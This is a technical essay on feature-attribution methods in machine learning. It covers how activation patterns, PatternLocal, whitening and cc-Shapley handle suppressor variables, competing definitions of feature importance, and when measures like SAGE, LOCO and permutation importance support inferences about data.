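The oldest of these corrections is the activation pattern, which Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed for linear classifiers. A linear classifier's weights w describe how to extract an estimate of the signal from the features, ŝ = wᵀx. The pattern describes the reverse, which is how the features change when the extracted signal changes. Write the features as a multiple of ŝ plus a remainder:

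x = a·ŝ + ε,

where ε is uncorrelated with ŝ. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ removes the remainder, so Cov(x, ŝ) = a·Var(ŝ). Since ŝ = wᵀx, the left side equals Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The pattern is therefore

a = Σw / Var(ŝ).

Dividing by Var(ŝ) scales every feature's score equally, so Σw is enough to compare features. For each feature, Σw sums its covariances with all the features the classifier reads, each multiplied by the classifier's weight on the feature it reads. In the heartbeat example, x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d, with weights 1 and −1. Whatever the heartbeat's variance v, the second channel's score is 1·v − 1·v = 0.

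The size of a suppressor's weight doesn't affect the pattern either. In Wilming and colleagues' version of this example, the signal enters the first channel with strength a₁, and the pattern of the perfect classifier is (a₁, 0) even when the classifier has to give the second channel five times the weight of the first.

The two-feature Gaussian example works in the same way. With the same numbers as before, x₁ has variance 1.8 (1 from the label and 0.8 from the noise), x₂ has variance 0.5, and their covariance is 0.506. The weights of f* are 0.703 and −0.711, so

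- x₁ scores 1.8 × 0.703 − 0.506 × 0.711 = 0.905
- x₂ scores 0.506 × 0.703 − 0.5 × 0.711 = 0

The formula that Wilming and colleagues print gives 0.202 for x₁ because it uses the noise covariance instead of the feature covariance. It still gives zero for x₂.

Gjølbye and colleagues note that this holds generally for linear discriminant analysis, whose weights are the inverse covariance matrix times the difference between the class means. Multiplying by the covariance matrix cancels the inverse and leaves the difference between the means, which is zero for any distractor. The pattern can also correct a misleading sign. In the earlier case with ε = 0.3, x₂ is positively correlated with the label and has a positive pattern score, although f* gives it a negative weight.

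As with M-plots, the suppressor's score is zero only if the classifier uses the suppressor optimally. A classifier that uses x₁ alone has pattern scores of 1.8 for x₁ and 0.506 for x₂, so the correction gives credit to x₂, which neither predicts the label nor affects the output. Redundant proxies also get credit because they correlate with the output of f*.

### Additive models and deep networks

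An additive model computes a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. People often consider these models interpretable because the curves can be plotted. But a suppressor can have a steep curve, just as it can have a large weight in a linear model. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends activation patterns to such models. Its method, PatternGAM, uses generative models that each treat one feature at a time. This restriction matters less here than elsewhere, because a purely additive model cannot learn interactions between features anyway, such as whether two coins match.

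For deep networks, *Learning how to explain neural networks* introduced PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which calculate a pattern for every neuron from the training data. PatternNet passes the output back through the network like a gradient method, but replaces each neuron's weights with its pattern. PatternAttribution replaces them with the product of weight and pattern. With a single linear neuron, both methods give the suppressor in the Gaussian example a score of zero.

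Adding a layer is enough to lose this guarantee. Suppose the network first computes

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂,

and its output is proportional to h₁ − (1 + k)h₂. This equals x₁ − k x₂, so the network is still Bayes-optimal. At the output, the pattern works as intended and gives h₂ a score of zero. But h₁ mixes the two features, and x₂ is correlated with it. The pattern of h₁ gives 70% of the credit to x₁ and 30% to x₂, so the suppressor ends up with 30% of the total under both methods.

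The zero in the one-neuron case arose because the output was uncorrelated with x₂. A hidden neuron may be correlated with x₂, because a later layer can remove the noise. Layer-by-layer patterns therefore depend on the order of the network's calculations, even if the function stays the same. Gjølbye and colleagues also note that both methods have shown weaknesses on the non-linear problems in XAI-TRIS, the tetromino benchmark described earlier.

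### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues avoid the hidden layers by applying the pattern to a simple approximation of the classifier around one input. Their method, PatternLocal, has four steps:

1. Describe the input in a simpler form h(x), such as its pixels, a set of image patches or a low-rank approximation.
2. Use LIME, KernelSHAP or a gradient method to fit a linear model with weights w to the classifier's behaviour near the input.
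3. Apply this linear model to real training examples, giving each an output ỹ = wᵀh(x), and give more weight to examples close to the input.
4. Find the vector u for which u·ỹ best reconstructs h(x) over these weighted examples. The entries of u are the attribution scores.

The last step minimises the weighted squared error plus a penalty λQ(u). If Q is the sum of squares, the score of feature j is

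uⱼ = Cov(hⱼ, ỹ) / [Var(ỹ) + λ],

where the covariance and variance use the weighted examples, with their means subtracted. This is the linear pattern again, calculated locally. Since λ divides every score by the same amount, it can't change their relative sizes. The penalty therefore made no difference in the main tests, which normalised each map before scoring it. A penalty on absolute values can set small scores to zero.

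The reconstruction uses the local model's output instead of the true label, because regressing on the label would describe the task rather than the classifier.

The small XOR problem from the same paper shows why a local approximation helps. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. An ordinary linear pattern would give every feature zero, because none of them is correlated with the label or with the optimal output. Near a particular input, however, the gradient is proportional to

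w = (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂),

so w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. The covariance of x₃ with the local output is the variance of d times w₁ − w₂ + w₃, which is zero. PatternLocal then gives x₁ and x₂ scores proportional to w₁ and w₂, and nothing to the suppressor.

This derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but weighting the examples by distance changes them. Gjølbye and colleagues claim that the result holds for any kernel (the function that sets the weights) that depends only on distance, but it requires a wide one. Take s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, let all three hidden variables have variance 1, and use a Gaussian kernel. At this input, x₁ and x₂ have scores of equal size, and the suppressor's score changes with the width of the kernel:

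| Standard deviation of the kernel | Size of the suppressor's score relative to x₁ |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.02 |

Within a very small neighbourhood, the weighting makes the features almost uncorrelated, so the pattern turns back into the gradient. A wider kernel removes the suppressor but includes examples where the local approximation may be wrong. In Gjølbye and colleagues' simulation of this problem, the suppressor's scores were close to zero, as expected with a wide kernel.

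On a larger version of XAI-TRIS, with 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods on the XOR problem. It also did so when the tetrominoes could move and rotate, as long as the background was white noise. On a smoothed background, it still beat the other attribution methods in that problem, but the Sobel and Laplace edge filters did as well or better. When the background of the XOR images was changed gradually from white to smoothed noise, every method except PatternLocal got worse. This supports the claim that PatternLocal corrects for suppressors.

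The results on brain scans with artificial lesions were less favourable. The classifier decided whether the lesions had a regular or irregular shape. Gjølbye and colleagues measured how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the image's largest distance, and what share of it lay outside them. They did this for whole maps and then for scores above 0.9 only:

| Method | Distance, whole map | Share outside, whole map | Distance, top scores | Share outside, top scores |
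|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 96.9% | 0.102 | 82.7% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97.1% | 0.196 | 97.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89.4% | 0.166 | 53.8% |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 89.8% | 0.158 | 55.4% |
| Input gradient | 0.124 | 93.3% | 0.171 | 80.4% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 95.6% | 0.185 | 100% |

On whole maps, PatternLocal beat only LIME. Its top scores were closest to the lesions, but all five gradient-based methods put a smaller share of their top scores outside the lesions. The gradient-based methods' results varied widely between images, though. Overall, the results don't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal "consistently outperforms existing methods". PatternLocal and LIME did worse partly because they scored whole patches, which can't follow the outline of a small lesion.

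The tests may also favor PatternLocal. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings by comparing its maps with the true masks on separate validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, while LIME had one and several other methods had none. A user with real scans would have no masks to tune with. PatternLocal also needs enough training examples near each input, and a given pixel or patch has to mean roughly the same thing in all of them. That is plausible for brain scans in a standard position but not for ordinary photographs.

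### Removing the correlations first

Suppression requires features that depend on each other, so another idea is to transform the data to make the features uncorrelated. Whitening transformations do this and also give every feature a variance of 1. Clark and colleagues tested four of these and a related method, partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that the others cannot predict linearly. They trained new classifiers on the transformed data. If the transformation is invertible, a user could instead keep the original classifier and put the inverse transformation in front of it.

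An invertible transformation preserves all the information, so the optimal predictions stay the same, but the weights move to new features. For the Gaussian example, with the same numbers as before, the optimal weights are:

| Transformation | Weight of the second feature relative to the first |
|---|---|
| None | −1.01 |
| Sphering | −0.39 |
| Optimal signal preservation | −0.29 |
| Cholesky whitening, x₁ first | −0.63 |
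| Cholesky whitening, x₂ first | 0 |
| Partial regression | 0 |

Sphering uses the covariance matrix to rescale the data and then rotates the result back, so that each new feature still corresponds to an old one. Optimal signal preservation does the same with the correlation matrix. Both methods leave the second feature with a nonzero weight because the new second feature is no longer a distractor. After sphering, for example, it is −0.319x₁ + 1.641x₂, which contains some of the signal.

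Cholesky whitening processes the features in order and removes from each one the part that earlier features predict. If x₂ comes first, it still measures only noise, and x₁ becomes a multiple of x₁ − k x₂. This combination contains all the information about the label, so x₂ gets no weight. Clark and colleagues report a non-zero weight for this order, but their formula reorders the features without reordering the class means.

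The zero from partial regression carries over to any number of features if the covariance matrix is invertible, although they also expect the method to fail with more than two. The weight of each transformed feature equals the original feature's entry in Σw divided by the variance that the other features leave unexplained, so partial regression gives zero to exactly the same features as the activation pattern.

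The results on images were almost the reverse. Sphering, optimal signal preservation and symmetric orthogonalisation (which matches sphering when the data have a mean of zero) nearly restored the scores on XAI-TRIS. Partial regression and Cholesky whitening helped less. Clark and colleagues tried Cholesky whitening with only one pixel order, row by row from the top left. The smoothing may have made partial regression less effective, because neighbouring pixels predict each other so well that little remains after the regression.

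The benefit also varied between attribution methods. All five transformations use only linear relationships, which Clark and colleagues suggest may make them less effective in the three non-linear problems. Even when a map improves, each score belongs to a mixture of pixels but is displayed at the position of a single pixel.

### Shapley values with causal context

Correlations alone can't show whether a feature is connected to the label through a collider. Martin and Haufe therefore use a causal diagram. Their method, cc-Shapley, keeps the usual Shapley weights but measures what a feature Xⱼ adds to a set S of other features by

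P(Y = 1 | Xⱼ, do(S)) − P(Y = 1 | do(S)),

where do(S) means setting the features in S by intervention instead of observing them. An intervention removes the arrows from a feature's normal causes. If a doctor set a patient's blood glucose to 140, the value would no longer be evidence about either breakfast or diabetes.

In the breakfast example, carbohydrate intake therefore gets a score of zero. It doesn't predict diabetes by itself, and it still doesn't when an intervention fixes the glucose. The glucose reading keeps its full conditional Shapley value, because breakfast has no causes in the diagram and setting it is equivalent to observing it. For a reading of 140, the scores are:

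| Breakfast | Glucose, both methods | Carbohydrate, conditional Shapley | Carbohydrate, cc-Shapley | Actual change in the probability of diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (60 units) | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Large (100 units) | 0.17 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.13 |

Conditional Shapley values add up to the change in probability from the overall rate of 15%, but cc-Shapley values don't. After a large breakfast, the probability of diabetes falls to 2%, yet the only non-zero cc-Shapley score is positive. A reader who saw just these scores would think the test had raised the patient's risk. Martin and Haufe accept that the scores need not add up, because the method treats the feature being scored and the context differently.

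cc-Shapley provably gives a feature a score of zero whenever every path between it and the label in the diagram is blocked while nothing is known about the other features. Unlike a pattern, cc-Shapley can still credit features that matter only in combination. For example, if the label records whether two coins match, each coin is a cause of the label, and its cc-Shapley score equals its conditional Shapley value.

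The method requires a lot of causal knowledge. Someone has to supply the causal diagram or infer it from the data, and the analysis assumes that no hidden variable affects several of the measured ones. The usual procedure then estimates how each variable depends on its causes, simulates the interventions, and trains two predictors for every feature in every context. With eight features, each has 128 possible contexts. The method is also harder to apply to images because a pixel doesn't represent the same thing in every picture.

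An algorithm can find the causal diagram in some cases, such as linear systems with non-Gaussian noise. Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 such systems at random and compared the regression coefficient of one feature with and without a second feature as context. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, but intervening on it left the coefficient almost the same.

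They also applied the method to measurements of eight proteins with a known causal diagram. For a model predicting the amount of one protein, PKA, many high measurements of another, P38, had negative conditional Shapley values. The cc-Shapley values were closer to each protein's individual relation to PKA. This is what the method should produce, but there is no independent way to check from these data which scores are right.

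Other causal versions of Shapley values give different scores in the breakfast example. Do-Shapley values measure the effect of changing the features on the label, so both features get zero, since neither causes diabetes. Causal Shapley values measure the effect on the model's output, which does depend on breakfast, so a large breakfast again gets a negative score. Asymmetric Shapley values add causes before their effects. In the version that Martin and Haufe consider, carbohydrate gets zero and glucose gets 0.78 or −0.13, so the scores sum to the whole change. Martin and Haufe object that this version would also give zero to a feature that the label affects only through another feature, but such a feature is a redundant proxy that f* doesn't use either.

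Cc-Shapley also does not explain a particular classifier, because it trains its own predictors of the label. Two classifiers that use different features would get the same scores. Martin and Haufe consider adding the classifier's output to the diagram as a variable, but point out that conditional Shapley values could still have collider bias. They prefer to score features against the label.

### What a corrected map leaves out

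The corrections need different information, and their scores leave out different things:

| Correction | What it needs | What it assumes | What the scores don't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern | Covariances of the features | A linear classifier that uses suppressors optimally | Which features the classifier reads |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Training data and access to every neuron | That each neuron's pattern separates signal from noise | How later layers cancel noise |
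| PatternLocal | Training examples near the input | Nearly linear behaviour over the kernel's width, and aligned features | The local effect of a suppressor |
| Whitening | Covariances and a new or converted classifier | That linear correlations cause the problem | The importance of the original features |
| cc-Shapley | A causal model of the data | A correct diagram without hidden common causes | What a given classifier does |

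Omitting the suppressor matters when its readings change. Suppose the sensor for x₂ in the Gaussian example drifts and adds 1 to every reading. The accuracy of f* falls from 96.9% to about 74.6%, well below the 86.8% achievable with x₁ alone. A gradient map would show that the classifier depends on this sensor, but an activation pattern gives the sensor a score of zero. An engineer who used the activation pattern to decide which sensors to maintain might neglect this one.

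A linear classifier's weights and pattern are easy to show together. If the classifier is optimal and the data are Gaussian with the same covariance for both labels, the two values for each feature distinguish all four kinds of feature. A suppressor has a non-zero weight and a zero pattern value, while a redundant proxy has a zero weight and a non-zero pattern value. Both values are zero for an irrelevant distractor and non-zero for an ordinary signal feature.

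## Is it a mistake to call a distractor important?

Calling a distractor important is a mistake if "important" means that the feature predicts the label by itself, but not if it means that the classifier's output depends on the feature, because even the Bayes-optimal predictor f* depends on suppressors. Researchers disagree about which meaning an attribution should report, and some prefer a third, that the feature adds information about the label beyond what the other features provide. When the data contain a suppressor, no single score can fit all three meanings.

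### The association criterion

Haufe and colleagues hold that an attribution method may give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature is associated with the label. They call this the statistical association property. The association must be marginal, so a suppressor has to score zero. A method that gave every feature a zero would satisfy the property, so they describe it as necessary for a useful attribution but not sufficient.

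They base their argument on three uses of attributions: finding errors in models and data, making scientific discoveries, and working out how to change an outcome. In each case, they argue, users take a high score as evidence of association, so a method that highlights suppressors will mislead them.

The danger is clearest when someone wants to change an outcome. Suppose doctors in an intensive care unit have a model that predicts deaths, and they search its attributions for something to treat. Changing a suppressor may change the prediction, but it won't prevent any deaths. The association criterion would exclude the suppressor, but it would still admit features that are just as useless to treat. Haufe and colleagues note that treating a symptom need not affect the condition behind it, yet symptoms meet the criterion because they are associated with their conditions. Doctors need causal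 knowledge to choose a treatment, and association can at best narrow the candidates.

The case is more mixed when the goal is to find errors. Haufe and colleagues discuss hiring models that put weight on a protected attribute such as sex or race. Such a model may be exploiting information in the attribute or removing the attribute's influence from other features. Suppose ability has the same distribution in two groups, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and a hiring test measures it exactly except that it scores one group 10 points too low. A model that adds 10 points for that group recovers everyone's ability, so group membership is a suppressor. With a cutoff of 115, 15.9% of each group pass. If an auditor saw a high attribution score for group membership and had the feature removed, the disadvantaged group's pass rate would fall to 4.8%.

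So a highlighted suppressor can mislead an auditor, as Haufe and colleagues say, but their criterion would not help her with the second model. Group membership is independent of ability, so the criterion requires it to score zero in both models, including the one that produces the disparity. The criterion concerns association with the true label, but she needs to know whether group membership is associated with the model's output.

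The two models also satisfy different definitions of fairness. Raskutti and colleagues describe demographic parity as independence between the output and the protected attribute, which only the first model achieves. They interpret individual fairness as requiring that changing the attribute alone not change the output, which only the second model achieves.

Haufe and colleagues also mention a developer who wants to know which features a model uses so that she can delete the rest. If she followed the criterion, she would delete suppressors and make the model less accurate. They accept that no single explanation can serve this developer, a regulator and a doctor, so the criterion cannot be necessary for every use of attributions.

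### What it means for a model to use a feature

The opposing view is that an attribution should describe the model, whatever the data are like. Janzing and colleagues take this position on Shapley values, and Sundararajan and colleagues built part of it into an axiom called sensitivity. If an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. In the Gaussian example, changing x₂ alone changes the output of f*, so no algorithm can satisfy both sensitivity, which requires a non-zero score for x₂, and the association criterion, which requires a score of zero.

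This dispute differs from the one over marginal and conditional Shapley values in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). Both kinds of Shapley value give credit to suppressors, so an explanation can be "true to the data" in that paper's sense and still fail the association criterion.

Haufe and colleagues reply that "using a feature" is ambiguous. They give the example x₁ = y − x₂, where x₂ is independent of the target y. The best model adds the two features and gets exactly y, so its output is independent of x₂ even though x₂ has a weight of 1. They also say that intervening on x₂ would not change the output, because x₁ would change by the opposite amount.

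The earlier breakfast example shows that this reply is right about data-entry errors and faulty sensors but leaves out the effect of diet. After an average breakfast of 60 units of carbohydrate, a glucose reading of 140 gives a 0.93 probability of diabetes. If the same patient had eaten 100 units, the reading would have been 156 and the probability would still have been 0.93. But if a clerk types 100 instead of 60 and the reading stays at 140, the probability drops to 0.02. A gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to the carbohydrate entry with the glucose reading held fixed, so it gives the wrong answer to a question about diet.

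### The exclusive-or test

The criterion works poorly when the label depends on a combination of features. In the earlier example where the label records whether two fair coins match, neither coin alone is associated with the label, so both must score zero. An attribution that satisfied the criterion would give every feature of a perfect classifier zero importance. The same is true of exclusive-or, where the label is 1 if exactly one coin shows 1.

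This matters for scientific discovery, where Haufe and colleagues' own example is a disease that depends on an interaction between unknown genetic factors. Suppose people get a disease if they carry exactly one of two independent gene variants. If half the population carries each variant, neither is associated with the disease on its own, so the criterion excludes both.

However, the exact failure requires a coincidence. If 30% of people carry each variant, the disease affects 70% of those with the first variant and 30% of those without it, so the association is easy to find. Suppressors need a similar coincidence to be exactly independent of the label. With enough data, most features in a real dataset would probably show some association with the label, so the criterion would exclude few of them. For example, the feature with ε = 0.3 in the Gaussian family meets the criterion, but its weight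 in f* has the opposite sign to its association with the label, and a user could still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

Martin and Haufe make the same objection to one-feature measures, but they still think that avoiding scores for features unrelated to the label is necessary for debugging models and for discovery. Their alternative, cc-Shapley, gives both coins credit, which is an error under the association criterion as written. Both also co-wrote *Explainable AI needs formalization*, whose April 2026 version still calls the criterion necessary. The group therefore handles exclusive-or by bringing in causal knowledge, but the one-feature criterion still needs revision.

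Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, describe a case that gives a good reason to bring in causal knowledge. The label and x₂ are independent coin flips, and x₁ is their exclusive-or. x₂ is pure noise and has no influence on the label, but the label can't be recovered from x₁ without x₂, so x₂ is a suppressor.

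If two coins together produce the label, the data contain the same four combinations of x₁, x₂ and the label as in the cipher, each with probability 1/4, so no test on the data can tell the two cases apart. Crediting interacting causes but not suppressors therefore requires knowing which variables caused which. With the right causal diagram, cc-Shapley credits both coins in the first case, but only the message in the cipher.

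### The opposite criterion

Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a different requirement, the minimal axiom. A feature's importance should be zero if and only if the feature is independent of the label given all the other features. Under this axiom, a suppressor is important but a redundant proxy is not.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues object to Shapley-based scores for the opposite reason from Haufe and colleagues. In their example, two Gaussian features have a correlation of 0.6, and the target is a multiple of the first. The second feature adds nothing once the first is known, but it explains 36% of the target's variance by itself. SAGE, the Shapley-based measure of how much each feature reduces the loss, averages this 36% with zero and gives the second feature 18% of the total. Reyero Lobo and colleagues call this a potential false discovery. Haufe and colleagues' criterion allows the second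 feature to be called important, because it is associated with the target.

Both groups appeal to scientific discovery, but they mean different kinds of discovery. A doctor looking for any marker of a disease would want to know about a redundant proxy, which might be cheaper to measure. If she already has the other measurements and wants to know whether one more test is worth its cost, she needs the minimal axiom.

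A measure based on the minimal axiom can give two nearly identical features scores close to zero, even if they are the best predictors in the dataset, because each adds almost nothing to the other. Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, which excludes perfect copies but not near-copies. They also accept that the right treatment of correlated features depends on the user's aim. For example, the number of rooms and the floor area overlap as predictors of house prices, and a user might discount both when looking for unique contributions but not when looking only for good predictors.

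### Five meanings of "unimportant"

Raskutti and colleagues do not look for one correct definition. They start from the opposite end and ask what a zero should mean, and they distinguish five main answers. This table applies their definitions to f* and the examples above:

| Meaning | A feature is unimportant if | Breakfast (suppressor) | Redundant proxy | One of two coins that produce the label |
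|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | changing it never changes the model's output | Important | Unimportant | Important |
| Marginal | it is independent of the label | Unimportant | Important | Unimportant |
| Conditional | it is independent of the label given all other features | Important | Unimportant | Important |
| Risk-based | removing it does not raise the lowest loss that a class of models can reach | Important | Unimportant | Important |
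| Causal | setting it to any value leaves the distribution of the label unchanged | Unimportant | Depends on the causal diagram | Unimportant |

The risk-based row assumes a model class that contains both f* and the best predictor without the feature. Linear models, for example, cannot use the coins, so removing one would not raise their loss.

A redundant proxy can be a cause of the label. If x affects a second feature m, and only m affects the label directly, then x adds no information about the label once m is known, but changing x would still change the label.

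The last entry for the coins treats a coin as causally unimportant because, if someone forced it to show heads every time, the coins would still match half the time. This may seem odd, since turning over one coin always changes whether that pair matches. The definition suits a policy for a whole population better than advice to one patient whose other features are known. Raskutti and colleagues seem to have had the effect in an individual case in mind in their experiments, because they list features of this kind as causally important.

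Some of the meanings agree under certain conditions. If an experimenter assigns a feature's value at random, the marginal and causal meanings agree, which is why randomised trials can use association as evidence of an effect. The risk-based and conditional meanings agree if the class of models is rich enough and only the true probabilities minimise the loss, as with log loss. The functional and conditional meanings can disagree when features are copies of each other. A model that averages two identical measurements depends on both, although neither adds information once the other is known.

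Raskutti and colleagues tested how much the choice of meaning matters. They generated ten kinds of synthetic data, computed scores with a range of methods, and judged the same scores under each meaning. Some of the data contained causal chains in which each feature affects the next and only the last affects the target directly. SAGE gave the earlier features in the chain a large share of the importance, which is an error under the functional, conditional and risk-based meanings but correct under the marginal and causal ones. They conclude that researchers should not compare methods on a benchmark unless the methods share a meaning of "unimportant".

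### What importance measures show about the data

An importance measure computed from a model can support conclusions about the data, but only under conditions that differ between measures. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) work out these conditions for global measures based on a model's loss.

Some of these measures, like permutation importance, replace a feature's values and record how much the loss rises. Conditional feature importance draws a new value that fits the other features of the same input, while relative feature importance draws one that only has to fit a chosen group G of those features.

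The SAGE value of a set of features is how much the loss falls when the model has access to them. Like Shapley values, it has a marginal and a conditional version. The surplus is the further fall in the loss from adding one more feature to the set.

Refitting measures train new models. LOCI ("leave one covariate in") trains a model on one feature alone and compares it with a constant prediction. LOCO ("leave one covariate out") trains a model on everything except that feature and compares it with the full model.

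| Measure of a feature | A non-zero value indicates | Conditions | Extra conditions for a zero to show independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Marginal association | Given the label, the feature is independent of the others | Optimal model for log loss, and the feature is independent of the others overall |
| SAGE value of the feature alone, marginal | Marginal association | Optimal model for squared error or log loss, and the feature is independent of the others | Log loss |
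| SAGE value of the feature alone, conditional | Marginal association | Optimal model for squared error or log loss | Log loss |
| LOCI | Marginal association | Optimal models for squared error or log loss | Log loss |
| Conditional feature importance | Association given all other features | None | Optimal model for log loss |
| LOCO, or SAGE surplus over all other features | Association given all other features | Optimal models for squared error or log loss | Log loss |
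| Relative feature importance | Association given G | Given G and the label, the feature is independent of the remaining features | Optimal model for log loss, and the feature is independent of the remaining features given G |
| SAGE surplus over G, or refitting with and without the feature alongside G | Association given G | Optimal models for squared error or log loss | Log loss |

Conditional feature importance replaces a feature's values with draws from its distribution given the other features. If the feature adds no information about the target beyond the other features, the new values have the same joint distribution with the target and the other features as the old ones, so the expected loss of any model stays the same. A non-zero value therefore shows conditional association without further conditions, even if the model is poor.

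The condition for permutation importance works in the same way, but it excludes suppressors, because a suppressor always depends on the other features given the label. The two noise terms in the Gaussian example show this dependence. A user would have to rule out suppressors before reading permutation importance as marginal association.

Under squared error, a feature with zero importance may still be associated with the target, because the best prediction is the average outcome given the features. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which one feature affects only the spread of the target, so the optimal model ignores it despite the association. This problem does not arise with two labels, because the average is then the probability of one label, which determines the whole distribution.

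LOCI and LOCO together can show which of the four kinds in the earlier table a feature is. With f* and log loss, x₂ in the Gaussian example has a LOCI of zero and a LOCO of about 0.32 bits, so it is a suppressor. An exclusive-or coin has a LOCI of zero and a LOCO of one bit. It must belong in the same cell because it cannot be distinguished from a cipher key using the data alone.

### The correction for marginal SAGE

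Reyero Lobo and colleagues dispute two rows of the table. Ewald and colleagues linked permutation importance and the marginal SAGE value to marginal association, and concluded that neither could indicate conditional association. Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that an optimal model ignores any feature that adds nothing to the others, so shuffling such a feature or averaging over it has no effect. If the model is optimal, a non-zero value of either measure therefore indicates conditional association.

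Ewald and colleagues' counterexample relies on one feature being an exact copy of another. In it, x₂ equals x₁, the target is independent of both, and the model computes x₁ − x₂, which is always zero and therefore optimal. Shuffling x₁ makes the predictions worse. Reyero Lobo and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others. Their argument also requires the shuffled inputs to lie in the support of the data.

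They further claim, wrongly, that marginal SAGE satisfies the minimal axiom, so a value of zero would also imply conditional independence. When the label is the exclusive-or of two coins, averaging over one coin always gives 0.5, so the marginal SAGE value of the other coin alone is zero, even though each coin is associated with the label given the other.

Nor does the claim hold for the full SAGE scores, which average a feature's contributions over different sets of other features. Take the heartbeat example as a regression problem, with x₁ = z + d and x₂ = d, where z and d are independent standard normal variables and z is the target. The optimal model computes x₁ − x₂. These are its squared errors when marginal SAGE replaces an unknown feature by its average:

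| Known features | Prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ | x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | −x₂ | 2 |
| Both | x₁ − x₂ | 0 |

Adding x₂ first raises the error by 1, and adding it second lowers the error by 1. The two contributions cancel, so the suppressor scores zero even though the optimal model depends on it. In general, if the optimal model is linear and the loss is squared error, a feature's marginal SAGE score is its weight times its covariance with the target. The score is therefore zero both for suppressors, which have zero covariance with the target, and for redundant proxies, which have zero weight in the model.

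### When the model is not optimal

Most of these inferences fail if the model is not optimal. Ewald and colleagues give a simple example in which the target and x₁ are independent standard normal variables, and a bad model predicts the target with f(x) = x₁. The model's mean squared error is 2, while a constant prediction of zero would have an error of 1. The measures give the following results for x₁:

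| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 |
| SAGE value of x₁ alone | −1 |
| LOCO, with an optimal refit | −1 |
| Permutation importance | 0 |
| Conditional feature importance | 0 |

The gradient correctly shows that the model depends entirely on x₁, and the two zeros correctly indicate that x₁ has no association with the target. But it would be wrong to take the non-zero SAGE or LOCO value as evidence of association.

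The minus sign is a useful warning. With squared error or log loss, the conditional SAGE value of a feature that is independent of the label cannot be positive for any model, because averaging the predictions over such a feature never increases the expected loss. A positive value is therefore much better evidence that a feature depends on the label than a merely nonzero value is, although in practice both are estimated with some error.

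LOCO can give a positive score to a feature that adds no information beyond the other features. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, x₂ is its square, and the target equals x₂. Since x₁ determines x₂, the second feature adds no information. But a linear model cannot square x₁, so removing x₂ raises its mean squared error from 0 to about 0.089, and x₂ gets a positive LOCO score.

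A poorly fitted model can also hide an association. In Raskutti and colleagues' synthetic data with 500 examples, LOCO missed features that mattered only through interactions, because the fitted models had not captured those interactions well.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues are more optimistic about trained models, because they expect training to filter features so that a good model relies mainly on those that add information. In a simulation with ten features, where neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.6, permutation importance was close to zero for a feature that added nothing. In a dataset of daily bike rentals, permutation importance was also close to zero for the year, while LOCI and conditional SAGE gave the year a clearly non-zero score.

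Ewald and colleagues' own simulation shows how the filter can fail. They trained a linear model with interactions on 7,000 examples with five features. The first two, x₁ and x₂, were independent of the target and almost identical to each other. The model explained 99.7% of the target's variance on new data, but it included the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. The two parts cancel almost exactly on real inputs, but not when x₁ is shuffled. This term alone then adds about 0.26 to the mean squared error, roughly 25 times the model's original error. Permutation importance therefore marked both features as relevant, although they carried no information about the target, alone or in combination.
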